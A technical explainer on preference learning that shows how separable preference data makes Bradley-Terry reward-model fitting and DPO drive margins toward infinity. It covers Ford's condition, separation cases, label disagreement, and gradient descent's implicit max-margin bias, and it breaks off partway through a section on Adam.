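# What separable preference data does to Bradley-Terry reward models and direct preference optimization

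## Preference learning as logistic regression

Developers first train large language models to predict text. A model with only that training will often continue a prompt in ways that are useless to the user, so further training has to push it towards the continuations people want. Nobody has a formula for a good answer, and expert-written answers are expensive. Asking someone which of two answers is better costs much less, and a large part of later training starts from records of such choices.

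Developers use these records in two main ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they fit a reward model, a network that gives each response a numerical score, and then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. In direct preference optimization (DPO), they use the recorded comparisons to adjust the language model's probabilities directly, without a separate reward model. Reward model fitting and DPO both minimize the logistic loss, which is also the loss used in ordinary logistic regression. Statisticians have long known that when a model can rank the data without a single mistake, this loss has no minimum, and training keeps enlarging the differences between scores for as long as it runs.

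### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one labeled "chosen" (the winner) and the other "rejected" (the loser). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced DPO, used the Anthropic Helpful and Harmless dataset, among others. This dataset contains 170,000 dialogues, each ending in two candidate responses and a human's choice between them.

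Human judges have since become less common. Lambert (2025) reports in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that most popular datasets for DPO now come from a strong language model that grades other models' answers. The developers of the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 took their chosen responses from Qwen 3 32B and their rejected responses from Qwen 3 0.6B, which has about a fiftieth of the parameters. In such data, the model that wrote a response determines its label.

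Learning from choices requires some assumption about how quality turns into choices, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives every item a positive strength p, and sets the probability that a judge prefers item i to item j equal to i's share of their combined strength:

P(i beats j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j)

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace the formula to Zermelo, who wrote of "playing strengths" in 1929, and to Bradley and Terry, who formalized it in 1952. Taking logarithms, so that r = log p, removes the restriction to positive numbers and gives the form that machine learning uses:

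P(i beats j) = σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any real number into a probability strictly between 0 and 1. A response three times as strong as its rival wins 75% of the time, and its reward r is higher by log 3, or about 1.1. Adding the same constant to every reward changes no probability, so comparisons can determine only the differences between rewards. The model also places all responses on a single scale, so, as Fang and colleagues point out, it cannot reproduce circular preferences like those in rock-paper-scissors.

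### Fitting a reward model

To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model and attach a small linear layer to its internal representation of the last token, the final word or word fragment of the text. The layer outputs one number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and a response y. Subtracting the loser's score from the winner's gives the margin of the pair:

m = r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)

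Under the Bradley-Terry assumption, the model's probability for the choice that the judge actually made is σ(m). Maximum likelihood, the standard recipe of picking the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable, then comes down to minimizing the average over all pairs of

−log σ(m) = log(1 + e^(−m))

A pair whose two responses get equal scores (m = 0) has a loss of log 2, about 0.693. The loss is 0.127 for a pair in the right order with m = 2, and 2.127 for a pair in the wrong order with m = −2. The loss always falls as m increases. Lambert reports that developers most commonly make a single pass over the data to avoid overfitting, which means fitting accidental patterns in the training set.

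The link to logistic regression is easiest to see when the reward is linear, meaning a weighted sum of measurable features of the response. Write φ(x, y) for the list of features and a for the list of weights, so that r(x, y) = a · φ(x, y). The margin becomes

m = a · (φ(x, winner) − φ(x, loser))

Logistic regression predicts the probability of a "yes" outcome as σ of a weighted sum of features. Here each preference pair is one observation whose features are the winner's minus the loser's, so the outcome is always "yes". The regression has no constant term because a constant would add equally to both scores and cancel. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) traces this interpretation to Böckenholt in 1988. It also works for items with no features, such as players in a tournament. Fang and colleagues represent each match as a list of numbers with +1 in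 one player's position, −1 in the other's and zeros elsewhere, which makes the regression weights the players' rewards.

A real reward model differs from this picture in that training also changes the layers below the final one, and therefore the features. The loss is still the same function of m, but m depends on the parameters in a more complicated way.

### Deriving DPO

After the reward model is trained, RLHF still has to train the language model, called the policy and written π, to produce high-scoring responses. Rafailov and colleagues used some simple algebra to show that this can be done without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Their derivation takes four steps.

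It begins with the objective that RLHF already uses. The policy should earn a high reward without straying far from a fixed reference model π_ref, normally the same language model before preference training:

maximize: average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π, π_ref)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. With the arguments in this order, it averages log(π / π_ref) over responses that the policy generates. The positive number β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference.

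The second step solves this problem exactly. Dividing by −β turns it into minimizing the average of log(π / π_ref) − r/β. Now define a candidate solution,

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible responses and makes the probabilities add up to one. In terms of this candidate, the quantity to minimize equals KL(π, π_opt) − log Z(x). Since Z(x) does not depend on π, only the divergence matters, and a divergence reaches its minimum of zero when the two distributions coincide. The best policy is therefore the reference model with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward. At β = 0.1, one extra unit of reward multiplies a response's odds against another by e^10, or about 22,000.

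Third, solve the same equation for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Any reward function can thus be recovered from its best policy, apart from Z(x), which is impractical to compute because it is a sum over every possible response.

The last step puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss, and here the obstacle disappears. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), and the subtraction removes it. Replacing the unknown best policy by the policy in training, π_θ, leaves the DPO loss for one pair (with the prompt dropped from the notation):

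−log σ( β log(π_θ(winner) / π_ref(winner)) − β log(π_θ(loser) / π_ref(loser)) )

Every term in it is a probability that a language model computes during normal training. Rafailov and colleagues also proved that the change of variables loses no generality. As long as the reference model gives every response a nonzero probability, each reward function has a counterpart of this form that differs from it only by an amount that depends on the prompt alone, which doesn't affect comparisons between responses to the same prompt.

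DPO spread quickly because it takes little compute to run. Lambert lists Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models trained with it or a variant. Lambert thinks reinforcement learning gives slightly better results, but that developers keep using DPO because it is simple.

### Implicit reward, log-ratio gap and margin

The quantity β log(π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) is the implicit reward of a response. It plays the part that the score r(x, y) plays in a reward model, and the margin of a pair is again the winner's reward minus the loser's. Separating out β helps to keep the units straight. Following the notation of Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, let h be the log-ratio gap:

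h = log(π_θ(winner) / π_θ(loser)) − log(π_ref(winner) / π_ref(loser))

Here h is the increase in the log-odds of the winner over the loser relative to the reference model, measured in nats (natural-log units). The margin is m = βh.

With the default β = 0.1 that Rafailov and colleagues used, a margin of 5 requires a gap of 50 nats, which means that the odds between the two responses have changed by a factor of about 5 × 10^21. Small changes per token can produce a gap this large because the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens. For two responses of 250 tokens each, an average shift of 0.1 nats per token, up for the winner and down for the loser, adds up to 50 nats.

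Because h measures change, a positive margin does not mean that the policy now favours the winner. Suppose the reference model gives the loser ten times the probability of the winner, and training produces a gap of 1 nat. The margin is positive, so DPO ranks the pair correctly, but the policy still generates the loser 3.7 times as often as the winner. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* and conclude from it that DPO and RLHF pursue the same objective only if the best RLHF policy already gives the winner the higher probability. That conclusion seems too strong. The substitution in the fourth step holds whichever response is more probable, and Azar and colleagues prove that the two objectives share the same best policy whenever the Bradley-Terry model describes the true preferences and the loss uses those preferences rather than a finite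 sample. If the reference model favours the loser strongly enough, that shared policy may also favour the loser.

DPO normally starts with the policy equal to the reference model, so every pair begins at h = 0 and m = 0, with a loss of 0.693. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, reduce DPO to logistic regression by approximating each margin as a linear function of the parameters around this starting point. The features of a pair are then β times the difference between the gradients of the winner's and loser's log-probabilities, and the regression weights are the changes in the network's parameters. The approximation makes it possible to prove theorems, but they acknowledge that it is not guaranteed to hold throughout the training of a large model.

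### The weight on each pair

Gradient descent, the procedure behind nearly all such training, repeatedly shifts the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. For one preference pair, that direction is

σ(−m) × (the direction that raises m fastest)

The factor σ(−m) is the gradient weight. It equals 1 − σ(m), the probability the model gives to the option the judge rejected. In DPO, the second factor is β times the difference of gradients that Sasaki and Sato use as features, but evaluated at the current parameters. The weighting seems to matter in practice, because Rafailov and colleagues report that a naive version without it can make the language model degenerate.

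| Margin m | Predicted probability of the recorded choice | Loss | Gradient weight σ(−m) | Log-ratio gap h at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.119 | 20 nats |
| 5 | 0.9933 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 | 50 nats |
| 10 | 0.999955 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 | 100 nats |

A pair at m = 0 has about 11,000 times the weight of a pair at m = 10, so training concentrates on pairs with small or negative margins. The weight shrinks roughly like e^(−m). Sasaki and Sato fairly describe the gradient as vanishing in size for easy pairs, but the weight in their formula is strictly between 0 and 1. Because it is positive at every finite margin, increasing a pair's margin always lowers the loss.

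### Separable data

A training set is separable if some reward function in the model class gives every pair a positive margin. Take a linear reward with two features, accuracy and brevity. In the first pair, the winner is 2 points more accurate than the loser and 1 point less brief, so the feature difference is (2, −1). In the second pair, the winner is 1 point less accurate and 2 points more brief, so the difference is (−1, 2). Weights of (1, 1) give both pairs a margin of 1, so these data are separable, and the average loss is 0.313. Weights of (10, 10) rank the responses in the same order but raise both margins to 10 and reduce the average loss to 0.000045. Scaling the weights up further brings the loss closer to zero, but no finite weights make it zero.

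If the second difference is instead (−2, 1), the negative of the first, the two margins cannot both be positive, because raising one lowers the other by the same amount. The loss is smallest when both are zero.

Large models are plausibly closer to the separable case. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, observe that preference datasets often have only one label per pair, or a few at most, while the policy can have billions of parameters, far more than there are pairs. A single label cannot show whether another judge might have chosen differently. Azar and colleagues note that when one response always wins, the Bradley-Terry model can match the preference probability of 1 only with an infinite difference in reward.

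With separable data, training can always lower the loss by enlarging margins that already have the right sign. In a reward model, larger margins push predicted probabilities closer to 0 and 1, whether or not people are that unanimous. In DPO, they mean larger log-ratio gaps, so the policy's odds between responses move further from those of its reference model.

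## When a Bradley-Terry fit has no finite solution

Statisticians first used the Bradley-Terry model to rate players and products from head-to-head comparisons, and they worked out long ago which sets of results give finite ratings. In the simplest version of the problem, each item has its own reward, which can take any value. No reward function is more flexible, so if no choice of these rewards agrees with every label, no neural network can either.

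### Ford's condition

Preference labels form a graph with a dot for each response and an arrow from winner to loser for each label. Ford proved in 1957 that a finite maximum-likelihood fit, unique up to a constant added to all the rewards, exists exactly when this graph is strongly connected, meaning that you can get from every dot to every other by following the arrows. Equivalently, however you split the responses into two groups, each group must contain a response that has beaten one in the other. Bong and Rinaldo (2022), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, credit the result to Zermelo's 1929 paper as well. Ford worked with the strengths p, and Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022), in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, showed that the same condition applies to the rewards r = log p.

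To prove the "only if" half of the theorem, suppose the graph is not strongly connected, so that no route leads from some response X to some response Y. Let the lower group contain X and everything reachable from X, and let the upper group contain all other responses. No arrow runs from the lower group to the upper one, so the upper group has won every comparison between them. Take any finite rewards and add a positive number c to every reward in the upper group. This raises the upper group's margins over the lower group by c and leaves margins within each group unchanged. If the groups were ever compared, the loss falls, so no finite rewards can minimize it. Otherwise, the loss stays the same, and the fit is not unique.

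The "if" half rests on a similar argument. Suppose one response's reward exceeds another's by D in a strongly connected graph of n responses. A route of at most n − 1 arrows leads from the lower-scoring response to the higher-scoring one. The margins along it add up to −D, so at least one is −D/(n − 1) or lower, and that label alone adds more than D/(n − 1) to the loss. Very large reward differences therefore produce a large loss, so the minimum lies at finite rewards.

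In a preference dataset, nobody compares responses to different prompts, so the graph of the whole dataset splits into separate pieces, at least one for each prompt. Shifting all the rewards in one piece relative to those in another doesn't change any prediction, so a finite fit exists as long as each piece is strongly connected on its own.

### Complete separation, quasi-complete separation and overlap

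Albert and Anderson (1984) divided logistic regression problems into three cases. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) shows what these cases mean for paired comparisons.

- Complete separation: some choice of rewards puts every winner above its loser. The graph has no directed cycle, a route that returns to its starting point. This is what "separable" means for preference data.
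- Quasi-complete separation: no choice of rewards does that, but some choice puts every winner at least level with its loser, and at least one winner strictly above. Some arrows lie on a cycle and others do not.
- Overlap: the only way to put every winner at least level with its loser is to make the two rewards equal in every comparison. Every arrow lies on a cycle.

Only overlap gives a finite fit. Three responses to one prompt, A, B and C, are enough to show all three cases:

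| Case | Labels | Lowest total loss | Reward differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete separation | A beats B, B beats C | 0, never reached | A − B, B − C and A − C all diverge |
| Quasi-complete separation | A beats B, B beats A, A beats C | 1.386, never reached | A − B settles at 0, while A − C and B − C diverge |
| Overlap | A beats B, B beats C, C beats A | 2.079, reached | All three settle at 0 |

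Fitted rewards can differ even when the preferences overlap. If another judge also prefers A to B in the last example, the best fit puts A's reward 0.84 above B's and 0.42 above C's. These differences are finite because the preferences still form a cycle.

In the middle row, the difference between B and C diverges although nobody compared them, because B has beaten A, and A has beaten C without ever losing to it. Butler and Whelan give a similar example with four teams. Teams a and b win one game each against the other, c and d do the same, and a beats c in the only game between the two pairs. That one game makes the maximum-likelihood probability that b would beat d equal to 1, even though neither b nor d played in it.

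*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) shows how badly a fit can go wrong when some comparisons are rare. In its example, three responses have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. Judges compare the first response with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. That single label favours the first response with probability 0.73, in which case the fitted reward of the first minus that of the third is plus infinity. With probability 0.27 it favours the third, and the difference is minus infinity. A policy trained to maximize the fitted reward would then choose the third response, even though its true reward is 0. The other 1,000 labels don't correct this error, and more data would help only if it included further comparisons with the third response.

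Wang, Shah and Ravi (2019) point out in *Stretching the Effectiveness of MLE from Accuracy to Bias for Pairwise Comparisons* that the unrestricted fit has infinite expected squared error, because any item can win all its comparisons by luck. Theorists usually avoid the problem by confining the rewards to a fixed range. In practice the failure is easy to miss, because software still returns numbers. According to Butler and Whelan, when an iterative fitting procedure reaches its step limit, it is usually because some of the estimates do not exist.

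### Why preference data are usually separable

Large tournaments often satisfy Ford's condition. Bong and Rinaldo prove that for d items the condition fails with probability at most 2/√d, or 2% for 10,000 items, provided that the comparisons carry enough information about every difference in strength. In preference datasets, however, a typical response appears in only one comparison, with one label, so its part of the graph is a single arrow, which cannot form a cycle. If each response's reward is a free parameter, such data show complete separation whatever the labels are, even if they are random.

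Asking more judges helps less than one might expect. Suppose that 80% of people prefer one response in a pair and that k independent judges label it. The chance that they all agree is

0.8^k + 0.2^k

which is 1 for a single label, 0.52 for three and 0.33 for five. Even ten labels leave an 11% chance of unanimity. In a dataset of 10,000 such pairs with five labels each, about 3,300 pairs would still have a diverging reward difference, although the true difference in every one of them is log 4, or 1.39. One contradictory pair is enough to rule out complete separation, but overlap requires a contradiction in every isolated pair. Repeated labels therefore tend to turn complete separation into quasi-complete separation.

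A figure of 80% is realistic, because it implies that two judges agree 68% of the time, which is close to reported rates. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites agreement rates of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers and 72.6% among OpenAI's labelers.

Real reward models do not have a free reward for each response, because all responses share the same parameters. The absence of cycles is then not sufficient, and the features matter too. With a linear reward, giving every pair a margin of 1 means solving one equation per pair:

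a · (φ(winner) − φ(loser)) = 1

If the feature differences are linearly independent, meaning none of them is a weighted sum of the others, these equations have a solution. Reversing a label only flips the sign of its feature difference, so the differences stay independent. The model can therefore fit any labels, including noisy ones. Linear independence requires at least as many features as pairs.

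A linear layer on top of a frozen language model usually falls short of that number, since the internal representation has a few thousand entries and preference datasets often have tens of thousands of pairs. Training the lower layers as well gives the model many more parameters to adjust. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained reward models on 57,900 pairs by adjusting 22.5 million parameters, 2% of the model's total. Under the linear approximation that Sasaki and Sato use for DPO, each trainable parameter supplies one feature. Having so many parameters makes separability plausible, although their number alone does not prove independence.

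A dataset can also be easy to separate because its chosen responses come from a stronger model and its rejected ones from a weaker model, as in the DPO data for Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3. Any feature that distinguishes the two models' writing then separates the whole dataset. Reward models pick up such features. In one dataset that Verhoeven and colleagues studied, the responses came from 21 language models, and the strongest predictor of how the reward models handled a pair was which model had written a response.

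### What no reward function can fit

Two opposite labels on the same pair cannot both have positive margins, so the best-fitting margin reflects how the votes split. If four judges prefer one response and the fifth prefers the other, the loss is lowest at a margin of m = log 4, where the predicted probability of the majority's choice is 0.8.

A cycle among responses to one prompt has the same effect, because reward differences cancel around it:

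(r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C) + (r_C − r_A) = 0

The reward differences around a triangle of responses sum to zero, so they cannot all be positive. This holds for any rewards, including the implicit rewards of DPO, and for models of any size. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, also prove the converse, that if the log-odds of preference sum to zero around every triangle, some reward function reproduces them exactly. They split the lowest loss that DPO can achieve into a part that shrinks as the network grows and a part that depends only on the triangles. Their analysis concerns the true preference probabilities, which they assume lie strictly between 0 and 1. A finite set of labels can be separable even when the underlying preferences are cyclic, as long as the cycle doesn't appear in the labels.

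Judges who are each consistent can still produce a cycle together. Suppose one judge ranks the responses A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three judges then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C and two prefer C to A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) uses this paradox, due to Condorcet, to show that three labelers are enough to produce group preferences that no reward function can represent. Taking the majority label for each pair removes the contradictions within pairs, but the three remaining labels form a cycle.

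Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) argue in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that a more capable model can run into more cycles. A crude representation hides disagreements about responses it treats as identical, while a finer one tells those responses apart and exposes cycles that no single score can fit. In their experiments, which included ratings of jokes and rankings of sushi, the excess loss was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions. But when the finer representation contains the cruder one, as their theory assumes, a reward function built on it can copy any reward function built on the cruder one. Separable data therefore stay separable with the added detail, and inseparable data may become separable. The best achievable loss also cannot rise, so the increases they measured presumably come from the fitting procedure.

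### How separable real datasets are

Many datasets leave little room for contradictions because of how their developers collected them. In PRISM, one of the two datasets that Verhoeven and colleagues used, people write their own prompts and score up to four responses on a scale from 1 to 100. Pairs derived from one person's scores cannot form a cycle. In the other dataset, Community Alignment, each person picks the best of four responses, which gives three comparisons won by the same response. Contradictions there require different people to judge the same responses, and only about 2% of conversations start from a prompt that the researchers supplied to make users' prompts overlap.

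When several judges label the same pair, they often disagree. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual labels behind two datasets that had been public only in aggregated form. In MultiPref, four judges labelled each of 10,000 pairs and diverged on about 39% of them. In HelpSteer2, three to five judges labelled each of 12,000 pairs and diverged on 24%. These counts leave out pairs on which all the judges saw a tie or had only a slight preference, so the share of pairs with some contradiction is probably higher. Unclear prompts or differences in taste, such as how long or detailed an answer should be, played a part in more than 75% of the disagreement, so most of it was not carelessness.

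Much of this disagreement never reaches the reward model. Zhang and colleagues note that developers normally take a majority vote, which leaves one label per pair, and that the original HelpSteer2 release also dropped pairs with high disagreement. Majority voting makes a three-to-two split indistinguishable from a unanimous vote in training, and both steps remove the contradictions that would have kept the fit finite.

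Two reports of training runs suggest that reward models have enough capacity to fit individual labels, but neither shows that they can fit all of them at once. Verhoeven and colleagues trained for three passes over the data and found that their models had memorized most of the training pairs by the end, even though performance on unseen pairs had peaked after the first pass. *Command A* (2025), a technical report from Cohere, describes heavy memorization in reward models and a collapse in performance when they are trained on the same data a second time.

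The clearest evidence against separation in practice comes from Wang, Zheng and colleagues. They trained ten reward models on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, each with the pairs in a different order, and averaged the ten margins for every training pair. About 25% of the averages were negative, so training did not come close to separating the data in these runs.

That result does not show that the data are inseparable. The dataset records one choice per dialogue, so contradictions should be rare, and a model can still have errors left when its developers stop training. Many of the labels the model failed to fit look like mistakes. On the 500 validation pairs with the lowest average margins, GPT-4 agreed with the human label only 16% of the time, and reversing the labels of the lowest-ranked fifth of the training pairs made them useful for training. A model that has learned the general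 pattern has to memorize such exceptions one by one, which probably takes much longer than a normal training run. By contrast, when the researchers trained a model on only the tenth of the data with the largest average margins, its training loss quickly fell to almost zero while its validation loss rose.

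## What gradient descent does on separable data

After a reward function ranks every training pair correctly, gradient descent can still lower the loss by enlarging the margins. For a single pair, a short calculation gives the margin's exact growth rate. With many pairs, the weights can grow in many directions that all rank the data correctly. For linear rewards, a theorem identifies the direction that gradient descent approaches.

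### One pair

Let x be the pair's feature difference, the winner's features minus the loser's, and let w be the weights of a linear reward (written a above), so that m = w · x. When the learning rate is very small, gradient descent behaves like a continuous process called gradient flow, in which the weights change at the rate

dw/dt = σ(−m) x

Here t is training time, the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. Taking the dot product of both sides with x gives the growth of the margin, where c is the squared length of x:

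dm/dt = c σ(−m) = c / (1 + e^m)

Multiplying by 1 + e^m and integrating from m = 0 at t = 0 gives

m + e^m = 1 + ct

At first, the margin m grows at a steady rate of c/2. Once e^m is much larger than m, m is close to log(ct).

| Margin m | Training time ct | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.4 | 0.127 |
| 5 | 152 | 0.0067 |
| 10 | 22,035 | 0.000045 |
| 15 | 3,269,031 | 0.0000003 |

Reaching a margin of 10 takes about 145 times as long as reaching 5, and each further increase of 5 multiplies the training time by e^5, or about 148. Doubling the length of a long run adds only log 2, or 0.69, to the margin. A plot of the margin against training time therefore appears to level off, although the margin has no upper limit. In the linear approximation to DPO, the same equation holds with a factor of β² inside c.

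### Why no finite weights are a stopping point

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved the general result for linear models. Write x_n for the feature difference of pair n and m_n for its margin. The gradient of the total loss is

−Σ σ(−m_n) x_n

Gradient descent can come to rest only where this is zero. Because the data are separable, some weights w* give every pair a positive margin, so w* · x_n > 0 for every n. The dot product of w* with the gradient is

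−Σ σ(−m_n) (w* · x_n)

At finite weights, every σ(−m_n) is positive, so every term in the sum is positive and the total is too. The gradient therefore isn't zero, and the loss has no minimum or other stationary point at finite weights.

Gradient descent still drives the loss to zero from any starting point if the learning rate is small enough. Each step then lowers the loss by at least a fixed multiple of the gradient's squared length. The loss cannot fall below zero, so these reductions have a finite total, and the gradient must go to zero. The sum above then goes to zero as well. Since all its terms have the same sign, each σ(−m_n) must go to zero, which happens only if every margin goes to infinity. The loss therefore goes to zero, and because the feature differences are fixed, the length of w must grow without limit.

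### The max-margin theorem

Soudry and colleagues then proved that the weights after t steps have the form

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

The vector ŵ is the shortest one that gives every pair a margin of at least 1. It points in the max-margin direction, the unit vector that makes the smallest margin in the data as large as possible. The smallest margin along that direction, γ, equals 1 divided by the length of ŵ. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets and grows no faster than log log t in the exceptions. As t grows, the first term outgrows the remainder, so the direction of the weights approaches that of ŵ.

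The proof uses the fact that a pair's gradient weight, σ(−m), shrinks like e^(−m) when its margin m is large. Suppose the model's parameters have settled into some direction, and one pair has a margin of 10 while another has 12. The first pair's gradient weight is then about 7 times the second's (e^2). Once training has doubled the parameters, the margins are 20 and 24, and the ratio is about 55 (e^4). The pairs with the smallest margin, called support pairs, eventually supply nearly all of the gradient.

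From then on, gradient descent adds only positive multiples of the support pairs' feature differences to the weights. The starting weights become negligible as w grows, so the limiting direction is itself a combination of these differences with no negative coefficients. If we rescale it so that the support pairs have a margin of exactly 1, we can write

ŵ = Σ α_n x_n, with α_n ≥ 0 and only support pairs in the sum

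A vector of this form is the shortest that gives every pair a margin of at least 1. If v is any other such vector, then v · ŵ = Σ α_n (v · x_n), which is at least Σ α_n. This sum equals the squared length of ŵ, since ŵ · x_n = 1 for each support pair. A dot product cannot exceed the product of the two lengths, so v is at least as long as ŵ.

The logarithm arises in the same way as for one pair. If the smallest margin is log t, the gradient has size about e^(−log t) = 1/t, and adding up 1/t over the steps gives about log t again.

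Two pairs with feature differences (1, 0) and (3, 1) illustrate the theorem. The first pair has a margin of at least 1 only if the first weight is at least 1, and the weights (1, 0) already give the second pair a margin of 3. So ŵ = (1, 0), the first pair is the only support pair, and the margins grow like log t and 3 log t. The first pair's gradient weight falls like 1/t and the second's like 1/t³, so after 1,000 units of training time the first pair's gradient weight is roughly a million times the second's.

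When we integrate the gradient flow for this example from zero, the second weight levels off at about 0.24 while the first keeps growing. When the first weight reaches 5, the weight vector is 2.7 degrees from the max-margin direction. When the first weight reaches 10, after roughly 150 times as much training, the vector is still 1.4 degrees away.

The second pair ends up with three times the margin of the first, and this ratio depends only on the features. It would be the same if 99% of people preferred the winner in the first pair and 51% in the second, as long as each pair had one label favoring the winner.

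### How fast the loss and the direction converge

The loss falls as 1/t, where t is the number of training steps. For almost every dataset, the distance between the direction of the weights and the max-margin direction falls only as 1/log t, and Soudry and colleagues give an example where it falls no faster. At that rate, halving the distance means squaring the number of steps. After a thousand steps, the first halving takes training to a million steps and the second to a trillion.

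Bao (2026), in *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics*, gives a short proof of the loss rate, using the simpler loss e^(−m) and features scaled so that no difference is longer than 1. If L is the average loss, the length of its gradient lies between γL and L. Under gradient flow, the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared length of the gradient, which is between γ²L² and L². Integrating gives

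1 / (1/L(0) + t) ≤ L(t) ≤ 1 / (1/L(0) + γ²t)

With γ = 0.01, the upper bound takes 10,000 times as long as the lower one to fall to a given level. A dataset can therefore be separable by such a small margin that a normal training run shows little sign of it.

The weights roughly align with the max-margin direction long before they align closely. In Bao's simulations, the direction of the weights stopped changing noticeably while their norm was still growing. For this early phase, Bao's proof typically guarantees only a cosine of about √γ between the weights and the max-margin direction, which for γ = 0.25 means an angle of 60 degrees.

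### When only part of the data is separable

Preference data with repeated labels often fall between complete separation and overlap. Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression*, showed that gradient descent then treats the two parts of the data differently. They put a pair in the separable part if some weights give it a positive margin without giving any pair a negative one. Among the remaining pairs, any weights that rank one pair correctly must rank another incorrectly, so the loss on those pairs has a finite minimizer, v̄. The weights approach a ray:

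v̄ + r ū, with r growing like log t

The direction ū is the max-margin direction for the separable part among directions that leave the margins of all the contradictory pairs unchanged. The error in the finite part falls roughly as 1/√t when the learning rate decays as 1/√t. The direction converges more slowly, again at about 1/log t.

The earlier example of quasi-complete separation, in which A beats B, B beats A and A beats C, illustrates this. The contradictory labels keep the rewards of A and B close, so both grow like (1/3) log t, while C's falls like (2/3) log t. B's margin over C therefore grows like log t, as fast as A's.

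Contradictory labels on a pair therefore limit the growth only in directions that would change that pair's margin. Each disputed pair rules out one dimension, so in a model with millions of trainable parameters, thousands of disputed pairs can still leave many directions in which the other pairs' margins can grow.

### Other losses and larger steps

Other losses besides the logistic loss also lead to the max-margin direction. In *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2019) found that whether a loss does so depends on its tail, meaning how fast its slope shrinks at large margins. If two pairs have margins g and 3g, the logistic loss gives the second pair a weight of about e^(−2g) relative to the first, which vanishes as g grows. If the slope shrank like 1/m² instead, where m is the margin, the ratio would stay at 1/9, so pairs with larger margins would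 never stop influencing the direction. Nacson and colleagues prove that losses with polynomial tails like this one can miss the max-margin direction, while losses whose slope shrinks faster than any polynomial reach it, provided that the weights and gradients converge in direction.

They also found that an exponential tail, which the logistic loss has, gives the fastest convergence possible with a fixed step size. If the loss's slope shrinks like e^(−m²), for example, their bound on the error in the margin falls only as 1/√(log t), because pairs with large margins produce so little gradient.

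Changing the step size has a much larger effect. Nacson and colleagues divided each gradient by the current loss, which cancels most of the gradient's shrinkage as the loss falls, and used steps proportional to 1/√t. The gap between the smallest margin, divided by the length of the weights, and its maximum then shrinks at a rate of log t/√t. The weights also grow like √t instead of log t, so the margins themselves become extreme much sooner.

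A large fixed learning rate can also make the margin grow faster. In the one-pair problem, a single step with a learning rate of 20/c takes the margin from 0 to 10, while gradient flow needs a training time of 22,035/c. With several pairs, such a step can put some of them in the wrong order, so the loss may rise before it falls. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) proves that for any constant learning rate, even one that makes the loss oscillate, the loss still eventually falls at a rate of 1/t and the direction converges at a rate of 1/log t.

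More recent work shows that large steps can make gradient descent much faster. *Minimax Optimal Convergence of Gradient Descent in Logistic Regression* (2025) reaches an arbitrarily small loss within 1/γ² steps by adapting the step size during training, and proves that this is impossible if the loss has to fall at every step. *Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2026) shows that a constant step size of 1/ε brings the loss down to ε in a number of steps that grows only as a power of log(1/ε). Wu, Marion and Bartlett (2025), in *Large Stepsizes Accelerate Gradient Descent for Regularized Logistic Regression*, found a similar speed-up even when a penalty on the weights keeps the minimizer finite. The number of steps alone is therefore a poor guide to how far the margins have grown.

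### Adam and AdamW

Developers usually train large models with Adam or its variant AdamW, not with plain gradient descent. Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of its gradient and one of the gradient's square, and changes the parameter by

learning rate × average gradient / (√(average squared gradient) + ε)

The stability constant ε, which defaults to 10^(−8) in PyTorch, prevents division by zero. As long as the gradient is much larger than ε, the numerator and denominator shrink together, and each parameter moves by about the learning rate at every step. The factor σ(−m), which slows gradient descent to logarithmic growth, cancels out. If the running averages keep up with the shrinking gradient, the margin of a single pair grows at a constant rate, so going from 5 to 10 takes about as long as going from 0 to 5.

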